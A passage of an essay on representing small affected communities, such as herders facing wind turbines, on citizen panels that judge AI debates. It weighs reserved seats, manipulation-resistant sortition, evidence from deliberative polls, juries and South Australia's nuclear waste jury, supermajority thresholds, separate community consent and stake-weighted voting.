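If a panel reserves only one seat for herders, the other members may ask the person in it what herders think, as though all herders thought the same. Theorists call this assumption essentialism, and Mansbridge considered it the greatest drawback of reserving places for particular groups. She recommended including group members who disagree with one another. In Congress, William Gray would not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. Mansbridge thought Congress represented African Americans better with both men than it would have with only one of them.

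Mansbridge wrote that one person is in theory enough to put a group's knowledge before a meeting, but that in practice several people come up with more ideas together and may be readier to voice an unpopular view. They can also show the majority that a concern is widely shared, and spread out when the work moves into small groups. She used these points to argue for seats in proportion to population, but for a group entitled to 0.8 of a seat, they support giving it well more than its share. If herders were divided 70 to 30 on a question, two chosen at random would include both sides only 42% of the time, and four would do so 75% of the time.

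Phillips distinguished representing a group from including some of its members. New Zealand's Māori seats represent a group, because voters on a separate Māori roll elect the people who fill them. Those members answer to a constituency, but such arrangements can confine people to their group's affairs. Extra members chosen by lottery, such as the herders, are only included. They may vote for the turbines, and nobody should read their votes as the community's consent. In the later conversation with Asenbaum, Phillips conceded that her early work had treated identities as too stable, but she still thought critics overstated the danger of essentialism.

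### Who counts as affected

James Morone and Theodore Marmor raised another common objection in 1981 by asking whether advisory boards should also represent left-handers, redheads and Lithuanians. Mansbridge replied that left-handers should have a voice when a body is discussing the design of surgical instruments, because they know something relevant, and that their interests should count whenever they conflict with other people's. Which groups need representation therefore depends on the topic under discussion. She also suggested three tests for whether a group is a good candidate for reserved seats: whether it has fewer seats than chance would give it, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them out. She expected reserved seats to become unnecessary once the barriers to representation had gone.

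For AI debates, matching the groups to the question is more useful than the three tests, because organisers can choose which group to protect for each debate. Herders would get reserved seats in the debate about grazing but not in one about school timetables. The choice would still be contentious. Poor households in the north might say that expensive electricity hurts them more than turbines hurt the herders, and the AI systems are debating, in part, how much each side stands to lose. One reason to favour the herders is that poor households are numerous enough to get seats in an ordinary draw.

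Whoever chooses the groups can also influence the result. Spada and Peixoto warn that a panel loses legitimacy if its organisers can't justify the categories they used. A company running debates about its own AI system should therefore not choose them alone. It would be safer to announce the reserved seats and the reasons for them before the draw, and to let groups that were left out apply for a place.

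### False claims of membership

Reserved seats give people a reason to lie about belonging to the group. British Columbia asked volunteers to confirm their Aboriginal ancestry and reported no further check. It contacted only people already in the pool, so outsiders could not join just to claim a seat. But in its letter it told everyone in the pool which answer would help them get one.

Ordinary quotas have the same weakness, since volunteers usually report their own traits. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that Leximin is easy to exploit because it raises the lowest chances of selection but doesn't limit the highest. Someone who guesses which rare combination of traits the panel needs, and claims to have it, can sometimes be certain of a seat. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which removes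 most of the reward for lying but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

Baharav and Flanigan's own method, Goldilocks, limits both extremes. It chooses the probabilities that minimise

highest chance ÷ average chance + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

where γ sets how much the organisers care about the unluckiest volunteers. With γ = 1 and data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to Leximin's result for the lowest chance and Minimax's for the highest. Baharav and Flanigan also proved limits on what a group of liars can gain, and these limits tighten as the pool grows.

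The strong version of that guarantee requires plenty of volunteers with every combination of traits found in the pool. Rare combinations are a problem for every algorithm, and members of a small affected community are likely to have one. In the pool of four herders and 392 other people, with four seats reserved for herders, an honest non-herder has a 9% chance of selection. If one non-herder falsely claims to be a herder, five people compete for those four seats and the liar's chance is 80%. No algorithm can lower that chance while treating the five claimants alike. Attracting more real herders would help, since the liar's chance drops to 44% with eight in the pool.

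The alternative is to check whether people who say they are herders really are. A register of herd owners might be enough, though it could miss family members who work with the animals. Asking a herders' association to vouch for people would let its leaders exclude their critics. Phillips thought quotas were harder to apply to ethnicity than to gender partly because it is difficult to decide who belongs. Design weights would reduce the temptation to pose as a herder, because an impostor who gained a seat would have only a fifth of a vote. They would not stop a wind company's ally from posing as a herder and telling the panel that the hills are never needed.

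### Too many seats

Organisers can also give a minority too many seats. Suppose 60% of the other members favour wind power after hearing the debate, and every herder favours grazing. With four herders, grazing averages 18.4 of the 40 votes and usually loses. With seven, it averages 20.2, and the expected verdict changes even though the herders have persuaded no one.

Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, found the same two opposite faults in American jury selection. In almost every US jurisdiction, each side in a trial may strike some potential jurors. He imagines 100 candidates, 70 blue and 30 red, for a jury of ten. If each side has 45 strikes, the side that prefers blue jurors can remove all 30 reds. Some legal scholars would instead let each side pick jurors. But with five picks each, the side that prefers reds can fill half the jury with them, although they are only 30%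 of the candidates.

Takatsuji's solution is to mix strikes and picks in a controlled order. In this example, the number of strikes one side has had must never differ by more than ten from nine times the number of picks the other side has had. Each side can then guarantee its favoured group a proportional share, here at least seven blues for one side and three reds for the other. The guarantee rounds down, so if eight of 400 candidates for a 40-seat panel were herders, their proportional share would be 0.8 of a seat and the method would guarantee them none.

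## What a few members or witnesses change

Two herders on a panel of 40 have two votes, but they have several days to talk to the other 38 members. If they change enough minds, they can win under ordinary majority rule. The evidence on whether a few people can do this comes from deliberative polls, criminal juries and one very large citizens' jury in South Australia, where members of the affected community spoke as witnesses.

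### Talking with a minority or about it

*Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) reanalyzes data from two weekend deliberative polls. The Australian poll, in February 2001, was about reconciliation with Aboriginal people. The Bulgarian poll, in April 2007, was about policy towards the Roma, who make up about 5% of the population and often live without running water or sewers.

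Both polls followed the same steps. Interviewers surveyed a representative sample of the country, and people interested in attending received briefing papers. Over the weekend, participants moved between small discussion groups and full sessions where they questioned experts, campaigners and policymakers. Then they answered the survey again.

In Australia, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the 339 non-Aboriginal participants to small groups with Aboriginal members and the rest to groups without. Everyone could hear the same experts, so any difference between the two halves at the end must have come from the small groups. In Bulgaria, the organisers also assigned people to groups at random but did not plan which groups would include Roma, and 189 of the 230 non-Roma participants ended up in groups with Roma members. That left only 41 people for comparison, though they had started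 with opinions and backgrounds similar to those of the 189.

The table shows majority participants' average support, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column shows the extra support in groups with minority members, after adjusting for what people thought beforehand.

| Policy | Before | After | Extra support in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: formally acknowledge past wrongs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
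| Australia: teach more Aboriginal history and culture | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Australia: help with health, housing, jobs and self-reliance | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Bulgaria: public help to replace or legalise illegal housing | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Each question had five possible answers, so one step on the scale is 0.25. A difference of 0.08 is equivalent to one participant in three moving a single step, say from neutral to agreement. Kim and colleagues suspect that the two Australian policies with no clear effect were so popular at the start that support had little room to rise.

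The rest of the weekend also affected support for acknowledgment. The Australian averages imply that support rose by roughly 0.11 in groups with no Aboriginal member and 0.19 in groups with at least one, so more than half of the rise in the mixed groups would probably have happened without an Aboriginal member. In Bulgaria, the same arithmetic suggests that support fell slightly in the groups without Roma and rose in the others, but 41 people are too few to be sure.

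Kim and colleagues then used the Australian data to examine why contact had an effect. One possible explanation was that people learned relevant facts. Three quiz questions tested this knowledge: when the census first counted Aboriginal people, when the authorities generally stopped removing Aboriginal children from their families, and what the Mabo court case decided (it opened the way to some native title claims). People in mixed groups scored slightly higher, but people with higher scores were no more likely to support any of the policies.

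The other candidate was participants' view of how disadvantaged Aboriginal people were in matters such as health, housing, income and imprisonment. Mixed groups scored 0.07 higher on this scale, and people who scored higher were more supportive of all three policies. Kim and colleagues conclude that contact works through a better understanding of disadvantage, but the 0.07 rise in perceived disadvantage went with a rise of only about 0.02 in support for acknowledgment (0.07 × 0.29), a quarter of the total effect. The study didn't randomise perceptions either, so some people may have come to support an apology first and seen Aboriginal people as more disadvantaged afterwards.

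Facts still matter, but some are more relevant than others. Herders' need for the hills in bad winters bears directly on whether to build turbines there, whereas the date of a census has little bearing on whether a government should apologise. Kim and colleagues concede that their quiz may have missed the knowledge that comes from seeing a situation as someone else does.

In Bulgaria, the effect of contact did not depend on how often someone had dealt with Roma before. There was weak evidence that contact had a larger effect on people whose earlier encounters had been bad, which would help a herder facing a hostile panel, but the result could easily be chance.

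### From opinions to votes

Kim and colleagues measured opinions, but a panel has to vote. We can roughly convert opinions into votes by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the spread of the Australian answers on acknowledgment after the weekend, and that members vote for grazing when their support passes some cut-off. Raising everyone's support by 0.08 would then turn 45% in favour into about 58%. Among the 38 panel members who are not herders, 17 votes for grazing would become 22. With the two herders' votes, grazing would win 24 to 16 instead of losing 21 to 19. But if only 20% of the others initially favoured grazing, the same increase in support would raise that to about 30%, and grazing would still lose heavily.

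Even this assumes that every member spends the weekend in a group with a herder. In Australia, 51 Aboriginal participants sat with 185 others, so they made up more than a fifth of the average mixed group. Two herders on a panel that splits into five tables of eight can sit with at most 14 of the other 38 members. If only those 14 are affected, grazing gains fewer than two votes. Organisers could have people change tables between sessions, so that more members sit with a herder, but each would do so for less time.

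### Black members of Florida jury pools

In a criminal trial, someone can lose their liberty because the group is absent from the jury. Lawyers strike potential jurors with the case in mind, and a prosecutor worried about a weak case may try harder to remove Black candidates. Comparing the verdicts of juries with and without Black members would therefore be misleading. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by looking at the pool from which the lawyers choose. They used felony trials in Florida, where the make-up of the pool changes from day to day largely by chance.

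Anwar and colleagues found that juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool contained at least one Black person. Comparing pools revealed a much larger effect than a simple comparison of seated juries would have.

Persuasion in the jury room can't be the whole explanation, because a Black person in the pool does not necessarily reach the jury. A lawyer who uses a strike to remove that person has one fewer to use on others, which changes the jury even if it is still all white. Florida also requires unanimous verdicts in criminal trials, so a Black juror who is seated can prevent a conviction without persuading anyone. A herder on a panel that decides by majority can't block a decision alone. The study is strong evidence that a small group's absence can change verdicts, but weaker evidence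 that one member can persuade a majority. It also cannot show which convictions were mistaken.

### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In South Australia, a jury of 350 people heard from the affected community when it considered whether the state should take nuclear waste from other countries. Britain had tested nuclear weapons there, at Maralinga and Emu Field, in the 1950s and 1960s. The land is home to several Aboriginal peoples. It remains contaminated and uninhabitable (Barry 2025, *Citizens’ Assemblies*).

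In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended building a facility to store and dispose of used nuclear fuel from abroad. South Australia's premier, Jay Weatherill, consulted the public before responding. *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, by the newDemocracy Foundation, a research group that designs citizens' juries, explains the reasoning. The foundation had heard that nobody would read the commission's report, which would leave the discussion to interest groups with fixed positions. It had also heard that citizens did not trust government agencies to handle their feedback neutrally.

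A first jury of about 50 people set the agenda in June and July. Weatherill told parliament that this jury had picked out the waste facility as the most significant of the commission's proposals (Parliament of South Australia, 2016). The second jury, of 350, met for six days over three weekends in October and November to decide under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

South Australia's citizens' jury on a nuclear dump heard more than 100 witnesses. Green Left's *South Australian ‘citizens’ jury’ rejects nuclear dump* (2016), an article in a campaigning newspaper that welcomed the verdict, describes a two-hour session in which more than a dozen Aboriginal elders spoke to the whole jury. A fair lottery would probably have put fewer Aboriginal people than that on the 350-member jury, about seven if they made up 2% of the state and were as likely to serve as anyone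 else.

Two thirds of the jurors opposed the plan under any circumstances, and one third supported pursuing it under conditions they set out. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* gives three reasons for the rejection: too little information, no confidence in the economic case, and a lack of Aboriginal consent. The jurors wrote that the government should accept that "the Elders have said NO". The Adelaide news site InDaily, in *Nuclear citizens’ jury*, called Aboriginal opposition a key factor that much of the media coverage had missed.

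The elders had some help from the premier. In September the Aboriginal leader Karina Lester, whose father lost most of his sight because of the Maralinga tests, had challenged Weatherill on national television to explain why he was pressing on despite Aboriginal opposition. He replied that a waste facility would not happen without "the explicit consent of traditional owners", and the jury quoted this in its report. Because the premier had already said that consent would be decisive, the elders only had to convince the jurors that they did not consent. Witnesses for another community might get the same attentive hearing and still lose if nobody has promised that its consent will count.

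It is hard to tell how many votes the session changed. World Nuclear News' *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal* reports a representative survey in which 43% of people supported pursuing the plan and 37% opposed it. Even if everyone else had opposed it, opposition would have reached only 57%, ten points less than on the jury. With 350 people, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either some supporters changed their minds or the people who volunteered were more hostile to the plan than the public was. The survey and the jury also answered somewhat different questions. To isolate the elders' effect, the organisers would have needed to record each juror's opinion just before and just after the session.

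### Complaints about the jury

The outvoted third wrote a minority report. According to World Nuclear News, it raised the possibility that the jury was biased, because the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers. People who already felt strongly about nuclear waste had more reason to give up three weekends, and quotas for age or sex would not correct for that.

The minority also objected to the witnesses. InDaily's *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list* (2016), an opinion piece by a critic of the jury, quotes the minority's complaint that every speaker on economics "clearly had a negative view of the industry". The critic blamed this on letting jurors choose the witnesses. An expert who had testified said in InDaily's *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016) that the jurors voted with stickers on a list of about 200 names.

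A vote like that can produce a one-sided list even if nobody intends it. Suppose there are five sceptical economists and five favourable ones, and each juror has four stickers. Two thirds of the 350 jurors lean towards the sceptics and spread their stickers evenly among them, and the other third does the same for the favourable economists. Each sceptic gets about 187 stickers and each favourable economist about 93. If the four most popular are invited, all four will be sceptics, although a third of the jury wanted to hear the other side. Herders would be left off the witness list in the same way if most jurors preferred to hear from engineers.

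InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reports that some jurors said they had voted for a group of witnesses, and accused the organisers of interfering in the selection.

Nigel McBride, who ran the business lobby Business SA, thought the jurors had been rushed and had "defaulted to fear". Business SA had its own stake in the matter, but the people who ran the process also had doubts. After the consultation's advisory board criticised the jury, Iain Walker of newDemocracy told InDaily (*REVEALED*, 2016) that he did not strongly disagree with the themes of the criticism. He added that groups of 50 work well and that groups of 350 "have a different social dynamic".

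Barry describes some of that dynamic. Early on, red dots appeared on jurors' name tags to mark those against the plan. When the minority presented its report, members of the majority heckled. The heckled jurors were an opinion minority, and by the jury's own account the majority respected Aboriginal people's wishes, so a panel can take the affected community's side and still treat its own dissenters badly.

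In hindsight, newDemocracy would have preferred several separate juries of 40 to 50 people that met at the end to look for agreement. Smaller juries would probably have improved the discussion but made it harder to include a small minority. If the organisers had split the 350 jurors at random into seven juries of 50, each would have had a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so on average two or three of the seven would have had no such member. The elders would have had to testify seven times or speak to all the juries together.

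Weatherill neither adopted nor rejected the verdict, and political support for the plan eventually faded. The government said it would not change its policy but would stay open to the question if the public mood shifted and both main parties agreed. If a referendum then showed broad support, the local Aboriginal community would have a final veto over any facility. In question time, recorded in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste* (2016), the opposition leader asked Weatherill to admit that the referendum would then not bind him. Aboriginal refusal had been one reason among several on the jury, but under the government's offer voters could not have overridden it.

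### A seat or a hearing

Hearings have a large practical advantage for very small communities. A lottery can't guarantee a seat to a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, but organisers can always invite its members to speak. This gives no one better odds of selection or extra votes, so it avoids the objections to oversampling.

Witnesses can also have a mandate to speak for their group. The South Australian jurors took the elders' words as a refusal on behalf of Aboriginal people, whereas a herder chosen by lottery could not give or withhold consent for other herders. But the value of that mandate depends on which witnesses are chosen. If a herders' association sends three people who all oppose the turbines, the panel will not learn that 30% of herders would accept them.

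But witnesses leave after they testify. Suppose a panel member suggests on the second weekend that herders could simply buy feed in bad winters. This sounds reasonable, and nobody at the table knows what feed costs or whether trucks can reach the animals. If a herder were on the panel, she could answer at once, provided the others let her speak, which depends partly on the voting rule. A witness who testified on the first weekend may never find out that anyone raised the point. Organisers can reduce the problem by bringing witnesses back shortly before the vote or by keeping one available by telephone.

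The Australian poll suggests that this continuing presence matters, since briefing papers and experts alone moved people less. But it didn't compare Aboriginal members with Aboriginal witnesses, so it doesn't show whether a session like the elders' would have moved people as much.

Serving on a panel is harder for minority members than appearing as witnesses. A herder on the panel may have to explain the bad winters at one table after another while also trying to learn about electricity prices, because she is both a source of information and a judge. Kim and colleagues did not study how Aboriginal and Roma participants experienced the weekends, and they warn that contact can feel different to the less powerful group, whose members may have different aims. The South Australian elders faced a much larger audience, but only for two hours, and more than a dozen of them shared the work.

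Unlike witnesses, members can vote. A community this small rarely has enough votes to change the outcome, but it matters that its members are in the room when the panel decides. Panels often revise their reasons and conditions at the last minute, and a herder who is there can point out that a promised winter corridor crosses a lake that no longer freezes. The drawback is that if the panel approves the turbines, the wind company can say that herders helped make the decision, whereas herders who were only witnesses could more easily say it was never theirs.

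These differences make it worth using both. Witnesses can give the panel an account the community has prepared, and a couple of panel members from the community can keep that account from being forgotten or distorted in the days that follow.

### When an AI debater speaks for the community

In an AI debate, the debater arguing for grazing would be the herders' closest substitute for a witness, and the panel might read its arguments without meeting a herder.

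Debate would fix one fault of the South Australian jury. Each answer has an advocate, so a majority cannot fill the witness list with people it already agrees with. The debater also takes over the explaining, which it can do for any number of panels without tiring or facing hecklers.

But the debater's job is to defend an answer, and the herders may disagree with parts of it or with each other. Some would accept turbines on two of the hills in return for a guaranteed winter corridor. If the debate offers only "grazing first" and "wind power first", neither debater gains by presenting that view. The debater for grazing has an incentive to describe the herders as united, while its opponent will look for a lone herder who favours turbines. A human member could just say that her neighbours are divided and that she is not sure herself.

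A debater can't refuse consent for the herders either. It can report that they have refused, if they have said so somewhere it can cite, but its opponent can dispute how many of them agreed with the refusal. The elders in South Australia could speak for themselves, so they did not need to prove what Aboriginal people thought by citing sources. An AI debater could also write a moving account of a family losing its animals in an icy winter, but unless it names a source, the panel can't tell whether the family exists.

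How much else is lost depends on whether Aboriginal and Roma members changed opinions by making new arguments or by being there in person. Kim and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no transcripts of the discussions. If new arguments changed opinions, a good debater who has talked to enough herders could reproduce most of the effect in writing. A transcript would lose much of the effect, though, if people changed their minds because it is harder to dismiss someone sitting across the table.

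An experiment with four kinds of panel could separate these explanations. The first would read only the AI debate, the second would also read written statements from herders, the third would hear herders say the same things in person, and the fourth would include herders as members. Comparing the first and second would show what the herders' own words add, and comparing the second and third would show what their presence adds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Australia, the experiment would need about 150 participants who are not herders for each kind of panel, or four panels of 40. That makes 16 panels in all, and somewhat more if members of the same panel influence one another's answers.

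Losing the effect of personal presence might not be entirely bad. Kim and colleagues measured support for policies that help a minority, not whether people judged those policies well. If people become more generous towards whoever is in the room, then seating herders puts poor households at a disadvantage unless members of those households are seated too. A written debate gives both groups the same kind of advocate. Whether that is better depends on whether sympathy for people in the room distorts the verdict or corrects for town dwellers having too little sympathy for herders to begin with. The Australian and Bulgarian results are compatible with either view.

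Organisers could recover part of what a transcript leaves out by giving herders a role in the debate. Before it starts, several herders who disagree with one another could record statements that both debaters may quote. After the debate, but before the panel votes, the herders could read the transcript and mark any claim about herding that they think is false, with a sentence or two of explanation. They would then be able to answer the claim about buying feed. Herders would again have to do some of the explaining, but from home, and a panel that had drawn no herders would still hear from them.

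## Supermajority rules and separate consent

Herders who testify, or who correct a transcript from home, can make sure that a panel knows about the bad winters, but the panel may still vote 38 to 2 for wind power. To prevent that, organisers have to change the rule for passing an answer. The simplest change is to require more than a bare majority.

### Who can block an answer

If a panel has n members and an answer needs a share t of the votes, it passes with ⌈tn⌉ votes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The number of members who can stop it by voting together is

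n − ⌈tn⌉ + 1

On a panel of 50 with an 80% rule, an answer needs 40 votes, so it takes at least 11 opponents to block it. The table gives the figures for a panel of 40 that includes two herders.

| Share of votes required | Votes to pass | Members who can block | Allies two herders need in order to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 60% | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| Two thirds | 27 | 14 | 12 |
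| 80% | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| 90% | 36 | 5 | 3 |
| 95% | 38 | 3 | 1 |

The two herders could block an answer alone only if it needed at least 39 of the 40 votes. Under an 80% rule, a group needs more than a fifth of the seats to block an answer. A lottery will often give that many seats to supporters of a large opposition party, but hardly ever to a community that makes up 2% of the population.

The rule therefore protects the herders only if enough other members already sympathise with them. If each of the other 38 members has a 30% chance of siding with the herders, they will find the seven allies they need 96% of the time. That falls to 66% if each member's chance is 20%, and to 8% if it is 10%.

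Organisers could reserve nine seats for herders, enough to block an answer without help. But all nine would have to vote the same way, and each herder would be about 14 times as likely as a neighbour to serve. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky makes a related distinction between supermajority rules in legislatures, which protect whichever legislators are in the minority, and arrangements that protect particular ethnic, linguistic or religious groups.

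### Why guides recommend 80%

Spada and Peixoto list four guides to citizen panels that recommend a threshold of about 80%, including one from the OECD. The reasons they quote are about broad support, not small communities. The OECD wants panels to look for a shared view and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that 80% of members should be fine with a recommendation. It considers 100% agreement unlikely, and arguably undesirable in a democracy that values pluralism. MosaicLab, which publishes another of the guides, warns that a decision passed by 51% leaves the other 49% dissatisfied and likely to protest.

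newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* recommends 80% as a way to move people's thinking away from adversarial contests between two sides. Carson and Schecter (2019), in *The Role of Voting in Citizens’ Juries*, explain how this works. They think an early vote makes members pick a side and defend it. A facilitator should instead ask opponents of a statement what would have to change for them to support it, and test the room for 80% only if the group is stuck. They expect the public to trust a recommendation reached this way more than one that won a narrow vote. They also acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied voting in such panels.

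This advice assumes that members can redraft what they are voting on. The judges of an AI debate can't win over the last few members by changing a sentence, so an 80% rule would probably leave them without a verdict much more often. (South Australia's nuclear jury, with its two-to-one split, would not have met the rule either.)

Spada and Peixoto report a newer argument for high thresholds, that they make up for small samples. If 80% of a panel favours an answer, a majority of the population would still favour it even if the panel's figure were off by almost 30 percentage points. A high threshold does guard against bad luck in the draw. If the region were evenly divided, a fair lottery for 40 seats would produce 32 or more votes for wind power only about once in 11,000 draws. But the threshold only makes the panel a better guide to what the majority wants, and the herders may need protection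 from that majority.

### What happens when nothing passes

Blocking an answer leaves the default in place, so a high threshold helps whoever prefers the default. If an AI system already advises against building on winter pasture, nine votes are enough to keep that advice. But nine votes can also protect a default that puts electricity first, and the herders then need 32 to change it, even though it may never have won a vote.

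McGann (2002), in *The Tyranny of the Super Majority*, based a general case against supermajority rules on this point. The mathematician Kenneth May had proved in 1952 that only majority rule treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds to every change in support. A higher threshold treats the options unequally because it favours the default, and therefore the people who prefer it.

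McGann considered the worst outcome a person could be stuck with because they could not find enough partners to overturn it. Raising the threshold can never improve that worst case and may make it worse, because any coalition large enough to meet the higher threshold would also meet the lower one. So someone who knew nothing about the default and wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose majority rule.

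One of McGann's examples has eight voters in three camps of three, three and two. Under majority rule, five votes win, so any two camps can form a majority and the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. If six votes are required, the two larger camps can still pass a proposal together, but the smallest camp and one larger camp have only five votes. The smallest camp therefore loses all its bargaining power, even though people often defend supermajority rules as a protection for minorities.

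This argument applies only partly to an AI debate. In a parliament, a small group can offer its votes on matters it cares little about in return for support on the one it cares about most. On a panel with one question and two fixed answers, the herders have nothing to trade. The organisers also usually know what the default is, and McGann accepts that a very high threshold helps minorities who like the default. A supermajority rule makes sense for the herders if change threatens them more than inaction does.

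A default that protects a minority can stop doing so even if nobody changes it. McGann points out that a high threshold preserves the wording of a law but not its effects, which depend on technology, habits and interpretation. Suppose the default reserves two hills for winter grazing. If icy winters become more common and the herds need four hills, the same wording protects the herders less, and changing it still takes 32 votes.

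Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, reaches a similar view through history. Supermajority rules began as an alternative to unanimity, when the medieval cardinals who elected popes could not all agree. In the past two centuries people have come to see them mainly as a way to restrain majorities, but Schwartzberg thinks they are bad at this. She calls such a threshold "a blunt instrument" because it gives a veto to powerful minorities as readily as to vulnerable ones. In the US Senate, for example, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster to delay votes, a tactic that now takes three fifths of senators to end. She also thinks giving a minority's judgments extra force fails to respect citizens equally, although she allows there may be good reasons for it in juries and for a narrow set of civil and political rights.

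One of her own examples shows why the idea remains attractive. In 2008, 52.3% of California voters backed a ban on same-sex marriage, six months after the state's supreme court had allowed it. A 60% rule would have defeated the ban. But if the ban had already been in the constitution, the same rule would have let 41% of voters keep it.

### The case for high thresholds

The best-known defence of supermajority rules comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he or she will be on. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that other people's decisions may do to this person, though only unanimity reduces it to zero. It also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best rule is the one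 that minimises the total of these two burdens.

This reasoning gives no special reason to choose 51%. When a decision could take away someone's property or rights, the expected harm stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so a sensible person would accept a lot of bargaining in return for protection. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock add that requiring everybody's consent need not prevent useful changes. If turbines are worth more to the region than they cost the herders, some payment would leave both sides better off.

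The argument depends on not knowing one's future position, but herders know that they are 2% of the region and will probably be outnumbered in every vote about land. Buchanan and Tullock say their analysis has little relevance where sharp racial, religious or ethnic divisions make coalitions predictable and one coalition has a clear advantage when the rules are chosen. McGann also recounts the political scientist Douglas Rae's objection that Buchanan and Tullock assume an unwanted action does far more harm than failing to take a needed one. If the two are equally harmful, majority rule is best.

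### Arguments that nobody made

Spada and Peixoto object to using a high threshold to make up for an unrepresentative panel. They expect the pressure for broad agreement to stifle criticism and produce shallow recommendations that suit the status quo. They also expect it to rule out large changes that most of the population might want, though they admit that no case studies of assemblies demonstrate this. Finally, they worry that members of minorities may lose interest when they see little chance of getting their way, but the evidence for this is indirect and comes largely from research on election turnout.

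Their remaining objection is the most serious for a small community. When a panel is choosing between A and B, the lottery that selects its members might leave out everyone who would have made the best arguments for B. Those arguments would have persuaded the whole panel, but without them it supports A overwhelmingly. No threshold for the final vote can fix this, because the members never heard the arguments.

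In the grazing debate, a high threshold protects herders least when the panel knows little about them, because a missing argument tends to make a vote lopsided. A panel with no herders looks at maps of apparently empty hills and votes 36 to 4 for turbines, which easily passes an 80% test. If someone had explained the bad winters, the vote might have been 22 to 18, and the proposal would have failed. Organisers therefore need members or witnesses from the community, whatever the voting rule.

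### Asking the community itself

Buchanan and Tullock's example of near-unanimity suggests a more precise rule, in which the higher threshold applies only to the people with most to lose. They note that when a town wants to change what an owner may do with a plot of land, it may need the agreement of nearly all the owners nearby, but not of nearly everyone in the town.

Separate consent applies this idea to a panel's verdict. "Wind power first" would pass only if a majority of the panel and a majority of herders both supported it. The herders would no longer need seven allies on the panel, or even a seat on it, to block the verdict. South Australia's government proposed something similar when it offered the local Aboriginal community a final veto over a nuclear waste facility.

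The herders would need a ballot of their own, however, because those on the panel can't consent for the rest. If 30% of herders would accept turbines and the panel includes one herder chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that this person will agree to something most herders reject. With only 400 herders in the region, organisers can ask them all. They could give every herder the debate transcript and the panel's reasons before the ballot, so that the herders and the panel vote on the same information.

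A double majority also requires two counts, but the second is often by territory. Schwartzberg describes British Columbia's 2005 referendum, in which the voting system proposed by a citizens' assembly needed 60% of all votes and a majority in 60% of the electoral districts. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the total vote. A count by district can stop a few populous areas from deciding for everyone else, but it doesn't protect a community that is outnumbered in every district, as herders could easily be.

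### Who belongs, and who may say no

Under separate consent, the result can depend on who is on the membership list. Suppose 280 herders oppose the turbines and 120 would accept them in return for compensation. If the organisers add 250 relatives who have moved to town, and nine in ten of them would take the compensation, the vote becomes 345 to 305 in favour, even though nobody has changed their mind. The organisers therefore need to settle the list before the debate.

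The American senator John C. Calhoun argued in the 1840s that government should act only with the approval of a majority in each class of people. McGann notes that the equal balance of northern and southern states in the Senate gave the South something like a veto of this kind until the 1850s. The veto protected a minority, the slaveholding states, but enslaved people, who suffered most from the decisions, had no vote.

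Even with a fair list, 201 herders could block something that the other 19,799 residents want. This is easier to accept if the others would only pay a little more for electricity than if they couldn't heat their homes. Poor households might ask for a veto too. If the organisers let herders veto "wind power first" and poor households veto "grazing first", both answers might fail, and the default would win again.

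A veto also gives its holders a reason to refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one. Buchanan and Tullock compare anyone with a veto to a monopolist, who can try to claim the whole benefit of an agreement. Suppose turbines would bring the region 10 million euros a year and cost the herders 2 million. Any payment between those figures would leave both sides better off, but they could argue for years over the amount. Some herders may also refuse any payment because they regard the hills as something they can't sell.

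Organisers could limit separate consent to answers that threaten a community's livelihood, or let 80% of a second panel override a refusal. An override would prevent a few hundred people from blocking something vital indefinitely, but it would again allow an informed majority to outvote them. Separate consent also shares the main weakness of a supermajority rule, which is that it protects the existing answer. If the AI system already favours turbines, herders could not change that by blocking a new answer. The organisers would have to make the pause in building the default, or require the herders' consent for current practice to continue.

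### Votes in proportion to stakes

The herders could have votes that count for more instead of a veto. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A stake is the difference the choice makes to someone's interests, so feeling strongly is not enough. They think equal votes suit national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes are very unequal, they see equal votes as disrespectful to the people with most to lose.

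To choose between options x and y, they give person i a voting weight of

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well the person's interests fare under x. The function f can give more weight to gains and losses among people who are badly off. If f is the square root, for example, a nine-unit loss from 25 to 16 gives a herder a stake of 1 (5 − 4), while a nine-unit gain from 100 to 109 gives a richer neighbour a stake of about 0.44.

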